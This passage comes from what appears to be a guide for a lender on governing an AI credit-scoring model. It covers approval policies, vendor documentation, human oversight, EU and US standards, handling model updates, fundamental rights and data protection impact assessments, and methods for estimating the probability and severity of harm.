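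Neither the law nor any standard sets an acceptable level of risk for the lender. Article 9 does require developers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The word "prior" is important for a policy because a team that has already seen that officers would overturn 4% of refusals can easily persuade itself that 5% was always a sensible limit.

The sample size needs fixing in advance as well. Suppose officers would overturn 6% of refusals in some group, twice the limit in the table. If they reread only 50 files, there is about a one-in-five chance that they will find at most one bad refusal, and the model will pass. With 400 files, its chance of passing drops below one in a hundred. At fifteen minutes a file, 400 files take 100 hours, which the lender can probably afford once a year for a few groups. A credit union with 400 applications a year could simply reread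 every refusal. (The officers can be wrong too, so this test measures disagreement with experienced staff, which is only a rough stand-in for error.)

Each approval should cover one version of a model and one use, because a general approval of "the credit model" would still apply after any number of updates. Approvals should also expire, so that whoever wants to keep the model has to justify it, rather than whoever wants to remove it. This puts into practice the "effective challenge" that bank supervisors have asked for since 2011, provided the approver's bonus does not depend on loan volume.

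### Vendors

A contract can require the vendor to provide the documentation listed in the 2024 text of Colorado's act, as well as things the act left out, most importantly advance notice of changes. CEN-CENELEC's draft quality management standard calls for developers to set criteria for choosing suppliers, verify what they deliver, and re-evaluate them over time. Under the draft, developers also remain responsible for any work they outsource. These practices would suit deployers equally well.

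The hiring tool could be harder to document than the credit model, because its vendor may have built it on another company's language model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's development and compliance teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU Act into questions for developers of such tools. They argue that a vendor that cannot get technical details from the maker of the language model may be unable to show that its own tool complies, and that the employer using the tool then struggles to oversee it. The lender should ask who supplies the underlying model and what that supplier discloses. If the supplier discloses very little, a stricter contract with the vendor will not help, because the vendor does not have the information.

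A large vendor may also refuse to negotiate with a lender of this size. For that case, the policy should either rule out the purchase or require the lender to do more of its own testing. Otherwise staff will sign the vendor's standard terms and treat the clause as optional.

### Loan officers and complaints

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand a system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These measures don't help if officers lack time, so the usable clause sets a minimum time per file. It also has officers read the file before they see the score.

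The lender can check whether oversight works by counting how often officers depart from the model. A rate near zero is suspicious, but it could also mean that the model is very good. Planting a few wrong scores among real files gives a clearer answer. If officers accept most of them, the review is a formality, and the lender should not count it as a mitigation measure. The same exercise also tests training, whereas attendance records show only who attended. CEN-CENELEC's draft asks developers to evaluate whether training has produced the competence they need.

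Complaints matter because they come from the people best placed to notice a harm. They also show that "incident" needs a broad definition. A lender that counts only outages as incidents would miss breaches of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, the third item in the EU Act's list of serious incidents. Unlawful discrimination in lending could qualify even if the software never malfunctioned.

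Other lenders may be using the same model. Colorado's text would have required a developer that received a credible report of discrimination from one deployer to warn the attorney general and all its other known deployers within ninety days. With that duty gone, the lender could ask the developer for a similar promise in its contract, so that it hears about problems other customers find first.

### What the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 add

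Colorado's text named two frameworks for judging whether a policy was reasonable: the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It also accepted other recognised frameworks if they were equivalent or stricter.

The NIST framework, published in 2023, divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers setting an organisation's policies, roles and working culture. "Map" covers establishing what a system is for and whom it may affect. "Measure" covers testing and tracking those effects, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to tackle first and acting on them, if necessary by switching the system off. Most of the lender's policy would fall under "govern", and most of its impact assessment under "map" and "measure". The framework breaks each function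 into specific outcomes, such as having an inventory of AI systems and a safe way to retire old ones, so it is a good checklist for finding gaps in a draft. It is free and voluntary, and NIST offers no certificate for following it.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements against which an outside auditor can certify an organization. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy, plan for risks, arrange internal audits, review the results and correct failures. The standard's main contribution is to make this work routine. A lender that wrote an excellent policy and then forgot about it could satisfy much of the NIST checklist on paper, but it should fail its next ISO audit. The two work well together, since an organization can use NIST to help decide what the policy should contain and ISO to make sure that somebody keeps applying it.

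An auditor who certifies a lender's management system examines how the lender manages its models but does not retest each one, so the certificate does not show that the credit model treats seasonal workers fairly. The legal value of either framework is also limited. In Colorado, the frameworks would have counted towards the reasonableness of the policy, but the presumption of reasonable care depended on meeting the whole section, including the assessments and notices. A separate defence would have protected a company that found and cured its own violation and otherwise complied with one of the frameworks. The repeal ended both roles. Korea's 2025 drafts, according to Baker Botts, relate their duties to the NIST framework, but the equivalence in the drafts is for measures that a company has taken under other laws.

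### The European standards

In the EU, a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect. This is a standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A high-risk system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's request to the standards bodies describes those requirements as Articles 9 to 15.

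EN 18286, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October, after its listing in the Official Journal. *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, from the British standards body BSI, says that companies using ISO/IEC 42001 can map their existing system onto the Act's obligations. They will still have work to do, because the standards have different aims. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 borrows several ISO clauses but redefines quality as compliance with the law, while ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation set most of its own objectives.

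EN 18286 is a standard for Article 17, which lies outside the range described in the Commission's request, so it is unclear how much legal protection the standard gives on its own. It also does not explain how to manage risk under Article 9. The 2025 draft only required developers to have a risk management system and referred to a second standard, prEN 18228, for the method.

That second standard was still a draft in early December 2026. The May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. It covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and, unlike the bank supervisors' guidance, expressly excludes risks to organisations. The Finnish comment period ended on 9 July, according to SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026), and DIN (2026), the German standards body, took comments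 until 11 November.

The last steps could go quickly, because CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that AI standards may skip the usual formal vote if the national consultation is positive. Comments from the consultation then wait for the next version, so the first edition could contain a flaw that somebody has already pointed out. The Commission must also assess the finished standard before listing it. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how these standards are developed. This request matters more than most procedural points because the standard will shape how developers decide what harm to applicants is acceptable.

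Both standards address developers, so the lender cannot use either to prove that its own policy is adequate, but it can use them to question its vendor. A vendor that follows EN 18286 should be able to say what limits it set for acceptable risk and whether it tested them on people with irregular incomes.

### Reviews, records and vendor updates

The legal texts differ a good deal on how often to review a system and how long to keep the evidence.

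| Text | Regular review | After a change | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, deployers | Assess each system, and check it for discrimination, at least once a year | New assessment within 90 days | Assessments and related records: three years after the system's last use |
| EU AI Act, developers | Continuous, with no fixed interval | New conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Technical documents: ten years from market launch. Logs: at least six months |
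| EU AI Act, deployers | Monitor the system in use | Update the FRIA if its contents are out of date | Logs: at least six months |
| South Korea, 2025 drafts | Regular, with no fixed interval | Update controls when models or uses change | Five years |

The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a lender. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the lender might already have deleted the log that would explain the refusal. But storing 40,000 people's bank statements for years is itself a risk, and data protection law requires the lender to delete personal data it no longer needs. A sensible compromise is to keep the score, the model version, the decision and the reason for three years, and to delete the supporting documents sooner where other laws allow it.

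Colorado's 90-day deadline would have run from the date the modified system became available, so the lender could have used the new version to decide about 9,900 applications before finishing its assessment. Its policy should require at least a quick check before the lender uses a new version for any decisions, and a full assessment if the check finds a problem.

That raises the question of what counts as a change, which is hard to answer when the vendor updates its model every month. Colorado's text counted only deliberate changes that created a new risk of discrimination. It excluded changes that came from a system's continued learning if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and the technical documentation included them. The EU definition covers changes that the developer did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that affect compliance or alter the system's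 intended purpose. Under both texts, a developer or deployer can avoid repeated assessments by describing future updates in advance.

This is reasonable for routine retraining if the description is specific. CEN-CENELEC's quality management draft suggests it could include the expected effect on performance, a way to tell versions apart, the test data and pass limits for each update, and the cumulative effect of all the planned changes. The lender should ask for the description. Without it, the vendor alone decides whether an update is significant, and it has an interest in deciding that it is not.

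The lender can also run its own check by keeping a fixed set of 5,000 past applications, scoring them with each new version, and counting how many decisions change. If more than 1% change, or more than 2% in any listed group, the lender should hold back the new version until it has done a fresh assessment. It should compare each new version with the last one it assessed, not with last month's. Twelve monthly updates that each change 0.5% of decisions would all pass a month-by-month check, but together they could change up to 6% in a year. Scoring the same applications every week would also reveal updates that the vendor failed to mention.

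Some important changes don't involve the vendor's software. If the lender raises its minimum score from 620 to 660, it will refuse more people with the same model, and it is doubtful that Colorado's definition would have covered that. The policy should treat a new minimum score, a new type of loan or a new group of customers as a change in its own right. Applicants' circumstances can also change while the lender and the vendor change nothing, for example when local farms move from seasonal contracts to payment by the crate. The lender won't receive an update notice for that, so it needs the yearly review even when the model hasn't changed.

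## Carrying out an impact assessment

The policy sets out when the lender's staff should assess a system and who can stop it. The assessment must establish how the credit-scoring model would affect the lender's own applicants, and should end in a decision about whether to use the model and on what conditions. Few organisations have much practice at these assessments, and their mistakes are a good guide to where the lender should spend its time.

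### What organisations do now

Some of the best evidence on current practice comes from *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), which advises EU institutions and governments. Researchers interviewed 38 people between summer 2024 and early 2025 about AI systems in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Eleven worked for developers, ten for deployers and five for organisations that both built and used AI. The other twelve were experts. The systems included tools for ranking job applicants, testing children's reading and predicting prisoners' behaviour, but none for lending.

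None of the developers or deployers had a structured way of assessing risks to fundamental rights. They checked data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks, and some tested for bias. Other checks were often informal. One organisation that used AI in asylum cases counted respect for applicants' rights among its "unspoken premises". Another, which used AI in recruitment, had measured bias by gender and age, but the results raised awareness without changing any process or policy.

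The interviewees also thought of only a few rights. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in employment mentioned the freedom to choose an occupation. A lender could easily make the same kind of mistake, covering privacy and bias thoroughly but never considering what happens to a plasterer who can't work because the model rejected their application for a van loan.

Their mitigation measures were just as patchy. Most relied heavily on human oversight, and FRA usually could not tell why an organisation had chosen a measure or whether anyone had tested it. For the prison system, the deployer said two audits had found no bias in the system's variables, but an expert told the researchers that the system seemed to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores. The study does not settle who was right, but an audit of a system's variables could miss a pattern that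 appears only in its results.

These findings come from a small sample that does not represent all developers and deployers, and most interviews took place before any official guidance existed. The researchers also had trouble finding people willing to talk. Those who agreed were probably more comfortable with their own practice than those who refused, so ordinary practice could be worse. Lenders may do better on testing, because bank supervisors have expected it for years, but there is less reason to think so for rights, which the supervisors' guidance does not cover.

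### What the laws require

The lender certainly has to carry out only one assessment, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its Irish applicants. Writing one assessment that meets the most comprehensive legal standard would still be sensible, because redesigning the credit-scoring model could also require a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

The Colorado General Assembly's 2024 text lists seven elements of an impact assessment, numbered below. *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, a copy of the current Article 27 on the data protection website RGPD, lists six, marked (a) to (f). California's privacy regulations and South Korea's enforcement decree have their own lists.

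| Subject | Colorado's 2024 act | EU AI Act, Article 27 | California, risk assessment | South Korea, impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and use | (1) Purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits | (a) The deployer's process that will use the system; (b) how long and how often | Specific purpose, and benefits to the business, consumers and the public | How people use the product |
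| People | Not listed separately | (c) People and groups it is likely to affect | Approximate number of consumers | People and groups whose rights it may affect |
| Harms | (2) Foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and steps taken against them | (d) Specific risks of harm to those people | Negative effects on consumers' privacy, and their causes | Rights at stake, and social and economic effects |
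| Data and performance | (3) Inputs and outputs; (4) data used to customise the system; (5) metrics and known limitations | Not listed, but (d) must take account of the developer's information | Categories of personal information; the system's logic, its limits and the use of its output | Indicators for judging the effects |
| Openness | (6) Transparency measures, such as telling consumers | Not listed | What the business tells consumers | Not listed |
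| Safeguards | (7) Monitoring, oversight and user safeguards | (e) Human oversight; (f) measures if harm occurs, including complaints | Planned safeguards | Ways to prevent risks and make good losses |
| Decision | Not listed | Not listed | Whether to go ahead, and who approved | Plan for improvements |

The lists of required contents in Colorado's AI Act and Article 27 of the EU AI Act each cover something the other omits. A lender following only Colorado's list could discuss discrimination at length without identifying which customers might be harmed. Article 27 requires it to identify those groups, which might include seasonal workers, but not to report how often the model's predictions about them are wrong.

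Element (f) of Article 27 covers only what the deployer does once a risk has materialised. Apart from human oversight, nothing in the list explicitly calls for preventing harm. FRA still treats mitigation as an essential part of the assessment, which is surely the better reading, but a lender whose only listed safeguards were oversight by loan officers and a complaints desk could claim to have covered every element.

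California's rules state the purpose of an assessment more clearly. The goal is to restrict or stop the use of personal information if the risks to consumers' privacy outweigh the benefits. The effects to consider can include discrimination. The business must also record the names and positions of those who reviewed or approved the assessment, which tends to make people read it more carefully.

South Korea's rules on what an assessment should contain are fairly full, but the duty to carry one out is weak. Companies must only "endeavour" to assess the effects on people's rights before they offer high-impact AI. A company that made no attempt would presumably be in breach, but it is hard to see how a regulator could prove that a poor attempt was inadequate. The stronger incentive may be commercial, because public bodies must give priority under the AI Basic Act to products whose suppliers have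 done an assessment.

None of the four lists includes consulting the people affected or comparing use of the system with not using one. An assessment can therefore be legally complete without either step, even though both can change the decision.

### Reusing the data protection assessment

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already covers part of what a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) requires. The original wording, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, requires the FRIA to "complement" a DPIA that already meets some of the obligations. A lender could have read that as permission to leave those parts out of the FRIA, or as a requirement to write a second complete document.

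Under Article 27(4), as amended by the European Union in July 2026, a deployer may cross-reference the relevant sections of its DPIA in the FRIA or copy the relevant parts into it. Article 27(5) already required the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, to produce a template questionnaire, and that template must now allow both kinds of reuse where relevant. The FRIA must still cover all six elements, so the amendment reduces drafting more than analysis.

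If the lender's DPIA is good, its FRIA will be short. The DPIA should already describe how applications move through the company and what personal data the model uses, which covers most of element (a). It will probably also contain part of (c) and (d). But organisations often use the DPIA to examine only data security and privacy. In that case, the lender would still have to write about unfair refusals, oversight by loan officers and what happens when an applicant complains.

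The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan website for data protection officers, shows how to combine a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) in one document. It starts with a single description of the project, the data and the AI system. The organisation then works out whether it needs a DPIA, a FRIA or both. The DPIA section has a place for the opinions of the people whose data the system uses, so one round of consultation can serve both assessments. The blank template is 64 pages long, which is a lot for a lender with a part-time risk officer.

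The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on the AI Office's own draft template. The final wording matters because a deployer has to submit the completed template to the authorities. But the FRIA rules do not apply until December 2027, so the lender can gather its evidence under the six statutory headings now and transfer it to the final form later.

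### The team and the system

The head of lending owns the credit model's risks and should lead the assessment. The team also needs someone who can test the model, someone who knows data protection and discrimination law, a loan officer who reads files every day, and a person from the call centre. FRA recommends combining legal, technical and social expertise. California requires the business to include the employees whose work involves the processing, which for this lender means the loan officers. They know, for instance, that nobody spends fifteen minutes on a file on busy Mondays. The risk officer should stay outside the team because they will approve or reject the result.

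The team should first describe the whole decision, including the steps outside the software. Suppose the model scores each application within seconds and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 620, except that an officer first reads the files with irregular incomes. The description should cover who sets the 620 threshold, how the system identifies an irregular income, what the officer sees on the screen, and whether anyone uses the score again later, perhaps to set a credit limit. Article 27 also requires the team to state the period and frequency of use. The lender uses the system every working day with no planned end date, but a stated period of twelve months fits better with its policy, under which every approval expires after a year.

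This description should come before anyone decides that a system needs no assessment. One expert interviewed by FRA said the users of a tool for spotting false complaints to the police had assessed nothing, because they believed the tool processed no personal data. Another expert disagreed. In other cases, people who worked with the same system gave different answers about whether it was high-risk. The lender can guard against this by asking the head of lending, the analyst and the loan officer to describe the process separately and then comparing their accounts, since any disagreement means at least one of them is wrong about how the lender makes decisions.

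### What the vendor must hand over

Much of the description depends on documents that only the vendor has. Besides the summaries of training data, test results and known limitations, Section 6-1-1702(2) of the Colorado General Assembly's text required the vendor to disclose the model's purpose, its intended outputs, and how the vendor had checked whether its data sources were suitable. The vendor also had to supply all other information the deployer needed to comply with its own duties, and any further documents reasonably necessary for understanding the model's outputs and monitoring it for discrimination. Subsection (3) covered, as far as feasible, documents for the impact assessment, including any the deployer's outside assessor needed.

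Under subsection (6), a vendor could withhold trade secrets, information that other laws protect, and anything that would create a security risk. The trade secret exception need not prevent an assessment. The lender needs to know how often the model wrongly refuses people with short credit histories, and a vendor can usually answer that without revealing the formula behind the score.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires similar information in the instructions for use of a high-risk system. These must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. They must also explain how to interpret the output and, where appropriate, give the system's performance for specific groups on whom the developer intends it to be used. Because this requirement covers only intended groups, the instructions for a model designed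 for salaried borrowers may contain nothing about seasonal workers. The lender would then be using the model on people for whom nobody designed or tested it. It should ask the vendor in writing whether the intended purpose includes applicants with irregular incomes. A "no" would be as useful as performance figures, because it would show that the system isn't intended for these applicants.

FRA suggests that checking whether the developer has supplied everything should itself be part of the FRIA. If something is missing, the lender has several options:

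- It can ask again, naming the exact item and the legal or contractual clause that requires it, with a date for the answer.
- It can produce the information itself by scoring past applications and having officers reread the refusals, as its policy already requires.
- It can restrict the use, for example by keeping seasonal workers out of automated scoring until it has results for them.
- It can refuse to buy or renew.

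Whichever option the lender chooses, the assessment should record what information was missing and what the lender did instead. "The vendor did not provide error rates for applicants under 25, so we tested 400 of their files" is much more useful to a later reader than a paragraph that sounds confident but doesn't mention the missing data.

Documents have limits even when the vendor cooperates. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that disclosure duties do not adequately address responsibility split among many companies. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A credit-scoring model is much simpler, but the lender's hiring tool may be closer to the paper's concern if its vendor built it on another company's language model. Each company could disclose everything it knows without anyone having tested the tool on the lender's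 own vacancies.

### Who could suffer, and how

The model affects both applicants and people who never apply. Refusing a car loan can hurt a partner who was going to share the car, and a guarantor may lose money on a loan that the lender should not have made. Some people will not apply because friends in the same situation were refused. The team should group applicants by how their finances differ from those of the salaried borrowers in the training data. These groups would include seasonal workers and recent immigrants, and might include people who have just divorced and whose credit history is mostly in a former spouse's name.

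FRA also advises checking the groups that discrimination and human rights law protect, such as older people, people with disabilities and ethnic minorities. These two lists need separate attention. Seasonal workers are not a protected group, but if most of the seasonal workers who apply to the lender come from one ethnic minority, a model that penalises irregular incomes may also discriminate unlawfully against that minority.

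The team can look for harms by starting from a person or from a list of rights, and should probably do both. Starting from a person means following one refused applicant through the next few months. They may turn to a more expensive lender, or lose their job because they can't get to work. Starting from a list means going through the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and asking how the model could affect each. FRA would always include privacy and data protection, equality, and access to an effective remedy, then add any others relevant to the particular use. A list catches harms that are hard to picture when following one applicant, such as the lender keeping bank statements for too long.

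Approvals can do harm too. If the model overestimates what someone can afford, the lender records a default, while the borrower has a debt that may take years to clear. A lender that thinks of risk as its own losses will count the first and forget the second. The team should also consider harm from a model that works as designed, and from staff who misuse it. For each harm it should write down who would suffer, what would cause it, and what evidence would show that it was happening. (How likely and how serious each one is comes next, once the list is complete.)

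Discrimination can be hard to detect because the lender may not know its applicants' ethnicity or religion. One organisation in FRA's study called this a paradox, since proving that it did not discriminate required data it was not supposed to have. Some interviewees used proxy data. A developer of recruitment software tested for ethnic bias using nationality, but admitted that this was a poor substitute.

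The European Union's 2026 amendments partly address this problem. The new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The lender would first have to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It would then have to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, delete it once the bias was corrected, and record why the data was needed. The article permits such tests but does not require them, so a cautious legal department may decide that it is safest not to test. A lender that reports "no evidence of ethnic bias" in its assessment should therefore state whether anyone tested for it.

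### Asking the people affected

Consultation is mostly voluntary. Recital 96 of the EU AI Act suggests that deployers could involve representatives of the groups affected, independent experts and civil society organisations. For data protection impact assessments, the General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives "where appropriate". California permits businesses to involve outsiders such as consumers and bias experts.

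Consulting applicants is useful even though they know nothing about credit models, because they know their own finances. The lender could interview ten people it refused last year and ten it approved, and talk to a farm workers' union and a debt advice charity. It might learn that workers are paid partly in cash in August, or that its website rejects photographs of handwritten payslips, so the model receives applications with no income listed. Testing the model would not reveal the second problem, because the model would correctly score the data it received.

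FRA's researchers did something similar on a small scale, speaking to 18 members of the public, six each about education, employment and policing. Several parents worried that a reading test might misjudge children who stutter or speak a dialect. In the group on policing, one person wondered how anyone could complain about a system they didn't know existed. Developers had already thought of accents, but people working with the police systems had touched on the question about complaints only indirectly.

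Eighteen people can't represent the public, nor can twenty borrowers represent 40,000 applicants. Interviews like these are good for finding harms but not for measuring how common they are. They can also become a formality. If the lender signs the vendor's contract in March and holds the interviews in May, the participants can influence very little. The lender should consult people while it can still withdraw, pay them for their time, and record in the assessment what each group raised and what it did in response, including its reasons for rejecting any suggestion. Charities and unions have small staffs and receive many such requests, so they will soon stop replying to a company that never changes anything.

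### Comparing the alternatives

An assessment of a single option tends to justify that option. The lender should compare the vendor's model with at least two alternatives, including continuing without it. Otherwise, the team cannot tell whether a harm comes from the model or from lending in general.

Without the model, the lender would need ten officers to decide every case by hand, and applicants would wait longer. Officers also have prejudices, which may be harder to detect than a model's because two officers can treat the same file differently. The lender could instead let the model approve the clear cases and have officers decide the rest. If the model could safely approve 60% of the roughly 160 applications a day, four officers could handle the remaining 64 or so. The model would then never refuse anyone, but an officer who knows that it did not approve an applicant may look for reasons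 to refuse them.

The fairest way to compare the options is to test them all on the same past applications, including many from the groups at risk. In FRA's final step, which has the same purpose, assessors consider whether the interference with people's rights is necessary and whether the benefits justify the risks, taking into account ways of reaching the same goal without AI.

An impact assessment may lead an organisation to decide against using a system. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, an article in the European Journal of Law and Technology, argues that public authorities are free to make that decision. It interprets Article 27 as a minimum, so an authority can assess a system more deeply than the Act requires or decline to use it, and developers cannot challenge the choice under EU internal market law. Public bodies might otherwise fear that rejecting a system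 whose EU paperwork is in order would be unlawful. A private lender has no obligation to buy a model, and its difficulty is more often internal, because before the assessment starts, a manager may have already promised the board that the model will cut costs.

### Measures, sign-off and notification

After listing the harms, the team should assign each one at least one mitigation measure or explain in writing why there is none. It should look first for ways to avoid the harm, then to reduce it, and only then to repair it. For example, if a lender's website rejects photographed payslips, the lender should fix the website. Having an officer reread the affected applications would work less well, and an appeals process would help only the few applicants who used it.

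Every measure should have an owner, a deadline and a test that would show whether it works. This requirement would have caught most of the weaknesses that FRA found. It would also discourage the team from writing "human review" next to every harm, since each entry would need its own evidence that reviewers catch that error. Measures can also interfere with one another. A developer of recruitment software told the researchers that removing bias on one ground can have unknown effects on others. If the lender drops postcodes from the model to protect one neighbourhood, the model may rely more on length of employment, which disadvantages younger applicants. The team should rerun all the tests after each change, not only the one that failed.

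The head of lending then presents the assessment, and the risk officer approves the system, approves it with conditions, or rejects it. The record should name both people and include any disagreement within the team. If the loan officer thought fifteen minutes was too short for an irregular file, for example, that objection could help explain a rise in the error rate a year later. An approval with conditions should also say what happens if a condition fails. If officers must reread all files with irregular incomes, the model should stop scoring those files when no officer is available.

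In the EU, a deployer that has completed a FRIA must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the filled-out template. For a firm regulated under EU financial services law, that authority will normally be its financial supervisor. Article 27 mentions no approval or waiting period, so the lender could notify the authority and start using the model the same day. Data protection law is stricter if the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the lender's measures. The lender must then consult the data protection authority before processing begins, and the authority normally has eight weeks to reply. This requirement gives a lender some reason to describe the remaining risk as moderate, which is another argument for having someone other than the head of lending approve the conclusion.

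### Choosing a method

Many methods exist for these steps, and no law prescribes a particular one. They differ mainly in how much they rely on discussion rather than on filling in a form.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, favours structured discussion. It sets out five phases and includes a questionnaire, but warns against reducing the FRIA to a checklist. It says the assessment must "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". The guide addresses public authorities in particular, which have to justify, for instance, why they use a system at all. A lender would have to adapt it, since it mainly has to justify whom it refuses.

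ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives guidance on when to do an impact assessment, who should take part, how to record and approve the results, and when to repeat the assessment. It covers benefits and harms to individuals and society. Companies that follow ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, must assess the impact of their AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42005 explains how. Because ISO/IEC 42005 contains guidance and no requirements, organisations cannot be certified against it, and following it creates no presumption of compliance with Article 27.

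The lender could sensibly use ISO/IEC 42005 to organise the work, since it is stronger on responsibilities and records, and the ECNL guide to decide what to ask, since it is stronger on rights. If the lender used only the standard, it would risk having a well-organised process run by people who can think of only two or three rights, a problem that FRA's interviews illustrate.

Quicker tools are also available. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority has released free desktop software for deployers, which rates four risk indicators for each right a system affects. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method for EU-funded researchers that uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right, with no numerical scores. *Fundamental Rights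 Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers advice to the same readers and states that it is not official EU guidance, so the lender could borrow from it but not cite it as proof of compliance.

Many of the people who spoke to FRA wanted a template or questionnaire. One said a checklist would help them consider risks they might otherwise overlook. This request and ECNL's warning are compatible if the form requires evidence. For example, it could include the question "Which group has the highest rate of wrong refusals, and how do you know?" rather than "Have you considered discrimination? Yes/No", which can be answered without any investigation.

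### Whether outsiders should do the assessment

Colorado's text also allowed the lender to hire a third party to complete the assessment, while Article 27 places the duty on the deployer.

An outside assessor has no loan target to meet and may have seen the same model fail at another lender. Outsiders may also have expertise that the lender lacks. FRA mentions a Dutch pilot of a government method for assessing algorithms, in which some of the participating public bodies lacked the skills to carry out the assessment. A lender with 300 employees may have nobody who knows both statistics and discrimination law. FRA concludes that self-assessment has clear limits, because some companies will look for loopholes and others do not know enough to recognise a risk. Several interviewees stressed the importance of outside oversight without being asked about it.

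The main argument against hiring a consultant is that the lender's own staff learn how the model fails by looking for the failures, and a consultant takes that knowledge away when the contract ends. Consultants also depend on the client for the next contract, and those who charge a fixed fee have a reason to hurry. One expert in FRA's study worked for a company whose method covers about 50 rights. To save time, the company starts by ruling out the irrelevant ones, based on what the system does and where. This is reasonable if the initial description of the system is right, but an outsider who relies on the head of lending's account could exclude the right that matters most. An outside assessor may also be unable to repeat the most important test, because Article 4a forbids other parties from having access to sensitive data that a deployer uses to test for bias.

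On balance, the lender should do the assessment itself and pay an outsider to look for faults in the draft. The outsider could choose which groups to test, interview the loan officers without their manager present, and attach a separate opinion that the lender may not edit. This would cost less than a full external assessment and keep the knowledge in the company. It would not replace a regulator, since the lender can decide not to hire the same critic again. FRA considers self-assessment adequate only alongside independent bodies with enough money and expertise to check it, and notes that some data protection authorities struggle to do their existing work.

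## Estimating harm and judging the risk that remains

The impact assessment gives the lender a list of harms, with the cause of each and the group of people who would suffer from it. To choose between mitigation measures, or to decide against the credit-scoring model, the lender also has to know how large each harm is and how much of it would remain with the measures in place. The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but it doesn't explain how to measure either part or how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the European Commission hasn't provided a method for calculating risk either, and shows that the choice of method can change the result.

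### Probability, severity and their combination

The probability of a harm depends on what the assessor counts as one event. Suppose one in every 2,000 loan refusals leads to the applicant losing their home, because the loan would have paid off rent arrears. The probability for a single refusal is 0.05%, which looks negligible. But if the lender refuses 17,500 applications a year, about nine people a year lose their homes, and at least one almost certainly will. Both probabilities are correct, so a lender that wants a reassuring assessment can report only the 0.05%.

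Harms that nobody has seen yet are also hard to estimate. If the lender follows up 300 refused applicants and none has lost a home, a simple frequency count gives a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this rewards organisations for collecting little data. A cautious assessor would instead use the highest probability reasonably compatible with the evidence, which is about 1% after no cases in 300 and about 10% after no cases in 30. This gives the lender a reason to collect more data, because checking fewer people means reporting a higher risk.

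Severity has no natural unit. Money works as a measure of extra interest payments but not of losing control of one's personal data. Courts do sometimes award money for such a loss. An EU court, for example, ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. But that sum compensates one person for one incident, and it would be odd to read it as the value of data protection. Ranking harms is easier than measuring them. Most people would agree that losing a home is worse than paying more interest, and that both are worse than waiting an extra day for a decision, even if they disagree about how much worse.

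The most familiar way to combine the two parts is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a harm, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The table applies this to three of the lender's harms, using invented severity points.

| Harm | Probability per application | Severity points | Product |
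|---|---|---|---|
| The decision comes a day late | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| A refusal sends a creditworthy borrower to a more expensive lender | 5% | 10 | 0.50 |
| A refusal costs the applicant their home | 0.02% | 1,000 | 0.20 |

Losing a home ranks last, below a day's delay, when the assessor gives it 1,000 points. It would rank first with 3,000 points, and the Act provides no basis for choosing between the two numbers.

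Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor sorts harms by severity and then estimates probability only for the serious ones. Starting with probability would discard rare but terrible harms before anyone looked at how bad they were. The lender could reasonably work this way. The loss of a home would then go to the top of the list whatever its exact score, and the lender would look for a simple precaution, such as having an officer call any applicant who mentions arrears before refusing the application.

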